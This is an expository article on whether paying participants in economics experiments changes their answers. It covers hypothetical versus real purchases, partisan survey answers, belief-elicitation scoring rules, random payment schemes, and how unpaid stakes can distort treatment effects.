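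Hertwig and Ortmann give four reasons why economists pay participants. Economists believe that pay makes results less variable. Money is easier to measure and hand out than most other rewards. Almost everyone wants more of it, and people don't tire of it during an experiment, as they might of chocolate cake. Most importantly, economic theories describe people trying to maximise something, such as profit, so a test of such a theory has to give participants something to maximise.

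Hertwig and Ortmann also looked for evidence in ten years of a leading journal on decision-making. Of 186 suitable studies, 48 used performance pay, but only ten tested its effect. In one of these, people bid for insurance against a 1 per cent chance of losing $40, which is an average loss of 40 cents. When the money was hypothetical, more people bid nothing and more bid very large amounts. Hertwig and Ortmann concluded that pay often brings decisions closer to the rational benchmark, though it doesn't guarantee good ones.

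The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Gneezy points out that five of the ten studies reported no significant main effect of pay. In at least four of them, paid and unpaid participants were in separate experiments, so something other than pay may have differed between them.

### Who has to prove that pay matters?

Hertwig and Ortmann wrote that experimental economists who never pay participants "can count on not getting their results published". They were describing the profession's strict convention, which they thought might be too rigid, although Gneezy calls the statement their "general rule". They wanted researchers to pay when earlier studies of similar tasks show that pay matters, but didn't think they had to when those studies show that it doesn't. If the evidence is mixed or missing, they wanted researchers to run the experiment both with and without pay.

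Camerer and Hogarth had already proposed a similar standard for journals. Referees who want to reject a paper only because its participants had no performance pay must show that pay mattered in most studies of similar tasks. Authors can defend a study without performance pay by citing studies in which pay made no difference. Where the evidence is mixed, journals should encourage, or perhaps require, authors to run the experiment both with and without performance pay. All experimenters would then share the cost of finding out when pay matters.

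Kühberger (2001), whom Gneezy quotes, objected that running both paid and unpaid versions of an experiment wastes money. He argued that nobody has a theory of which features of a task make pay important, and that if we had one, we wouldn't need the comparison. But researchers could hardly develop such a theory without making many such comparisons.

Gneezy would keep performance pay as the standard practice in economics but objects to making it a condition of publication, because that would exclude many useful psychology experiments and favour researchers with large budgets. He suggests paying for the main decision and using simple unpaid questions for secondary measures, such as attitude to risk. The evidence he cites on unpaid risk questions is mixed. Dohmen and colleagues (2011) found that a general unpaid question about risk predicted some of the risks Germans took. Eckel, Wilson and Yang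 (2025) found that paid choices between gambles gave more stable results over time than survey questions.

Davis and Durham (2001) object that people often do important things without being paid, so behaviour in a paid experiment may not be typical. Hertwig and Ortmann partly answer this objection by saying that theorists should state what kind of motivation their theories cover. A theory of how traders respond to prices needs a test with money at stake, while a theory of how people form first impressions may not.

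### What people say they would buy

Unpaid answers are especially unreliable when people predict their own spending. In the earlier shopping experiment by Cummings, Harrison and Rutström (1995), 31 per cent of people said they would buy and 9 per cent did. Murphy and colleagues (2005) found a smaller gap when they combined 28 studies that measured real and hypothetical values by the same method. According to Gneezy, the median ratio of hypothetical to real values across 83 comparisons was 1.35, so people who would really pay $10 might typically say they would pay $13.50.

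The two results are more compatible than they look, because a small exaggeration of value can greatly increase the number of people who say they would buy. Suppose a calculator costs $10 and its value to different people is spread evenly between nothing and $11. About 9 per cent of them will buy it. If everyone overstates its value by 35 per cent, about 33 per cent will say they would buy it, because anyone who values it at more than $7.41 will report a value above $10.

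Camerer and Hogarth listed purchases among the tasks with no standard of good performance. Hertwig and Ortmann disagreed, arguing that what people say they would pay can be judged against what they would really pay. They have a point, because someone who says they would buy a calculator is making a prediction that can be wrong, even though wanting the calculator isn't an error.

Researchers can't always use real purchases. Governments use surveys to value things nobody sells, such as an unpolluted coastline, and after the Exxon Valdez oil spill a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow drew up standards for these surveys. Better questions may make hypothetical answers more accurate. Gneezy describes an experiment by Blumenschein and colleagues (1998) in which more people said they would buy than actually bought. When the researchers counted only the hypothetical buyers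 who were "definitely sure" they would buy, they could no longer detect a difference.

### Do party supporters believe what they say?

Survey answers about politics can also mislead because people may give an answer that flatters their party even if they doubt it. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered Americans small payments for correct answers to factual questions and for admitting that they didn't know. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank sharply, and Bullock and colleagues concluded that it "may be more illusory than real". Prior, Sood and Khanna also found in 2015 that paying for accuracy narrowed the gap.

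Offering people a dollar gives them no information about unemployment, so it probably didn't change many people's beliefs about the facts. It could have made them search their memories harder, stop giving answers just to support their party, or admit that they were guessing. Bullock and colleagues found that people were often aware that they didn't know the answer, so guessing probably accounts for part of the gap.

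For example, suppose 70 out of 100 supporters of one party say that unemployment fell, compared with 30 out of 100 supporters of the other. In each group, 30 people don't know and choose the answer that suits their side. If payment leads them all to say "don't know" instead, 40 people in the first group and 30 in the second still say that it fell. The gap drops from 40 percentage points to 10, although nobody has changed their mind.

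Paying for correct answers could also understate real disagreement, because someone who distrusts official statistics might still give the official figure to collect the money. Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, reports a later study in the *American Journal of Political Science* that attributed party differences over facts mainly to genuine belief.

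Researchers could test whether payment changed what people believed or only what they reported by questioning the same people again a week later, without pay. The gap between their answers should stay smaller if their beliefs changed, and widen again if only their reporting did.

### When explaining the payment distorts the answers

Economists often want to know how likely participants think something is, so they have designed payment rules that reward honest answers. These rules can be hard to understand. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a popular one, the binarized scoring rule, on students in Pittsburgh. The students were told the chance that the experimenters would pick a red urn instead of a blue one, and only had to report that chance.

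If a student reported a chance of *q*, they had a 1 − (1 − *q*)² chance of winning $8 when the urn was red and a 1 − *q*² chance when it was blue. If the true chance of red is *p*, their overall chance of winning is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so honesty gives the best chance of winning. With a true chance of 80 per cent, the possible reports include:

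| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All the students read that an honest answer would give them the best chance of winning. Those who also saw the odds in numbers gave a false answer 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for those who didn't. When the true chance was not 50 per cent, the figures were 53 and 20 per cent. Among students who saw the odds, over half of these false answers lay between the true chance and 50 per cent. Some students said they liked having a 75 per cent chance of winning whichever urn came up.

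Moving towards the middle also cost the students very little. An answer that was 10 points off lowered the chance of winning $8 by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. Only two of each student's 30 answers counted for payment, so the expected cost was about half a cent per answer.

The distortion was large enough to change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund on gender and competition. Men were more overconfident than women when participants didn't see the odds, which helped explain why more men entered a tournament. When the odds were shown, the gender gap in reported confidence disappeared.

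Both groups had the same money at stake, so this result isn't evidence against paying people. Danz and colleagues cite other studies in which paying for stated beliefs worked better than not paying. A sensible compromise is to pay, tell participants that answering honestly is in their best interest, and offer the formula to anyone who asks. Only one of the 60 students in the group without the numbers asked for it. The problem extends beyond one rule, however. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed the most popular ways of paying for beliefs and concluded that the incentives in these methods discourage honest answers.

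### Paying for one decision at random

Many experimenters ask for a series of decisions and pay for one or two of them, chosen at random. This stops people's winnings from building up and affecting their later choices, but it reduces the expected payment for each decision. If a correct answer earns *S* dollars and only one of *k* answers counts, raising the chance of answering one question correctly by *g* increases expected earnings by *Sg*/*k* dollars.

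Suppose a correct answer earns $20, and thinking harder would raise a participant's chance of success by 10 percentage points but is tedious enough that they would want at least 50 cents to do it. If the answer is certain to count towards their payment, thinking harder adds $2 to their expected earnings, so they do it. If only one answer in 20 counts, it adds just 10 cents, so they don't.

Making the prize 20 times larger would restore the incentive but remove the saving. Paying $1 for each correct answer to 20 questions costs the same on average as picking one question at random and paying $20 if the answer is correct. Random payment therefore saves money only by lowering the expected stakes, unless people overestimate the chance that a decision will count.

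In the studies Camerer and Hogarth reviewed, random payment seemed to work about as well as paying for everything, at least for simple choices, but they called for more careful tests. Later results give some reason for caution. In a £5 Dictator Game, people with a one in ten chance of being paid gave about as much as people dividing imaginary money. Gneezy also describes an experiment by Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt (2015) in which people's apparent attitudes to risk differed substantially across nine ways of paying for the same choices between gambles.

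### Levels and treatment effects

An unpaid experiment can get an average wrong and still measure correctly how something changes that average. The reverse can also happen. Suppose researchers want to know whether a photograph makes people give more to charity, and half of the participants see one. The table shows average gifts with real money and two possible results with hypothetical money:

| | No photograph | Photograph | Effect of photograph | Overall average |
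|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real money | $4 | $6 | $2 | $5 |
| Hypothetical money, result A | $7 | $9 | $2 | $8 |
| Hypothetical money, result B | $5 | $5 | $0 | $5 |

In result A, people exaggerate their generosity by $3, but the researchers still find the right effect. In result B, the overall average is exactly right, but the researchers wrongly conclude that the photograph makes no difference.

Fitzgerald (2024) makes this point in general form in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*. Suppose hypothetical money raises the average gift by *h* when there is no photograph, and changes the photograph's effect by *i*. The overall averages then differ by *h* + *i*/2, but the error in the treatment effect is *i* alone, so comparing the averages cannot reveal it. In result B, *h* is $1 and *i* is −$2, so the overall averages are the same even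 though the treatment effect is wrong by $2.

Researchers do rely on such comparisons. Fitzgerald looked at 36 articles that cited either of two studies finding little difference between paid and unpaid averages, and a third of them used the citation to justify unpaid data. He also reanalysed three experiments that varied both the stakes and something else:

| Experiment | Difference in average between real and hypothetical stakes | Treatment | Change in treatment effect with hypothetical stakes | 95 per cent confidence interval for the change |
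|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing €5 in a Dictator Game | 9.3 points | Giving money instead of taking it | −9.5 points | −20 to 1 |
| Buying yogurt | 18 points | Virtual-reality shop | 5 points | −11 to 21 |
| Anchoring in Nairobi | 6 points | Each extra point in the anchor | 0.02 points | −0.13 to 0.16 |

The differences in averages poorly predicted the changes in treatment effects. But none of those changes was statistically significant, so the three experiments don't establish that leaving participants unpaid distorts treatment effects. The anchoring comparison has a further weakness, because every student answered the unpaid question first.

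Fitzgerald's argument also justifies some unpaid research. People exaggerate what they would buy, but an unpaid survey might still correctly show which of two packages sells better. Gneezy suggests that real money is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction, so hypothetical choices may be enough when only the direction matters. There are exceptions, such as a study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2024), cited by Fitzgerald, in which donation-based incentives made people less willing to say they would get vaccinated but more likely to do it.

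Applying Camerer and Hogarth's standard to a treatment effect takes more participants. To find out whether pay changes the effect, researchers have to run the experiment both with and without pay. Measuring the difference between two effects as precisely as a single effect takes four times as many people, so an experiment that needed 200 participants would need 800.

Fitzgerald thinks such tests would seldom help anyone else, because each result applies to one treatment and one outcome. He would keep real stakes as the norm and allow random payment to reduce the cost. He defends random payment by pointing out that economists already trust thousands of results from Holt and Laury's list of gambles, in which participants are paid for one choice in ten. By his own argument, though, the list's popularity can't show whether those treatment effects would be the same if every choice were paid.
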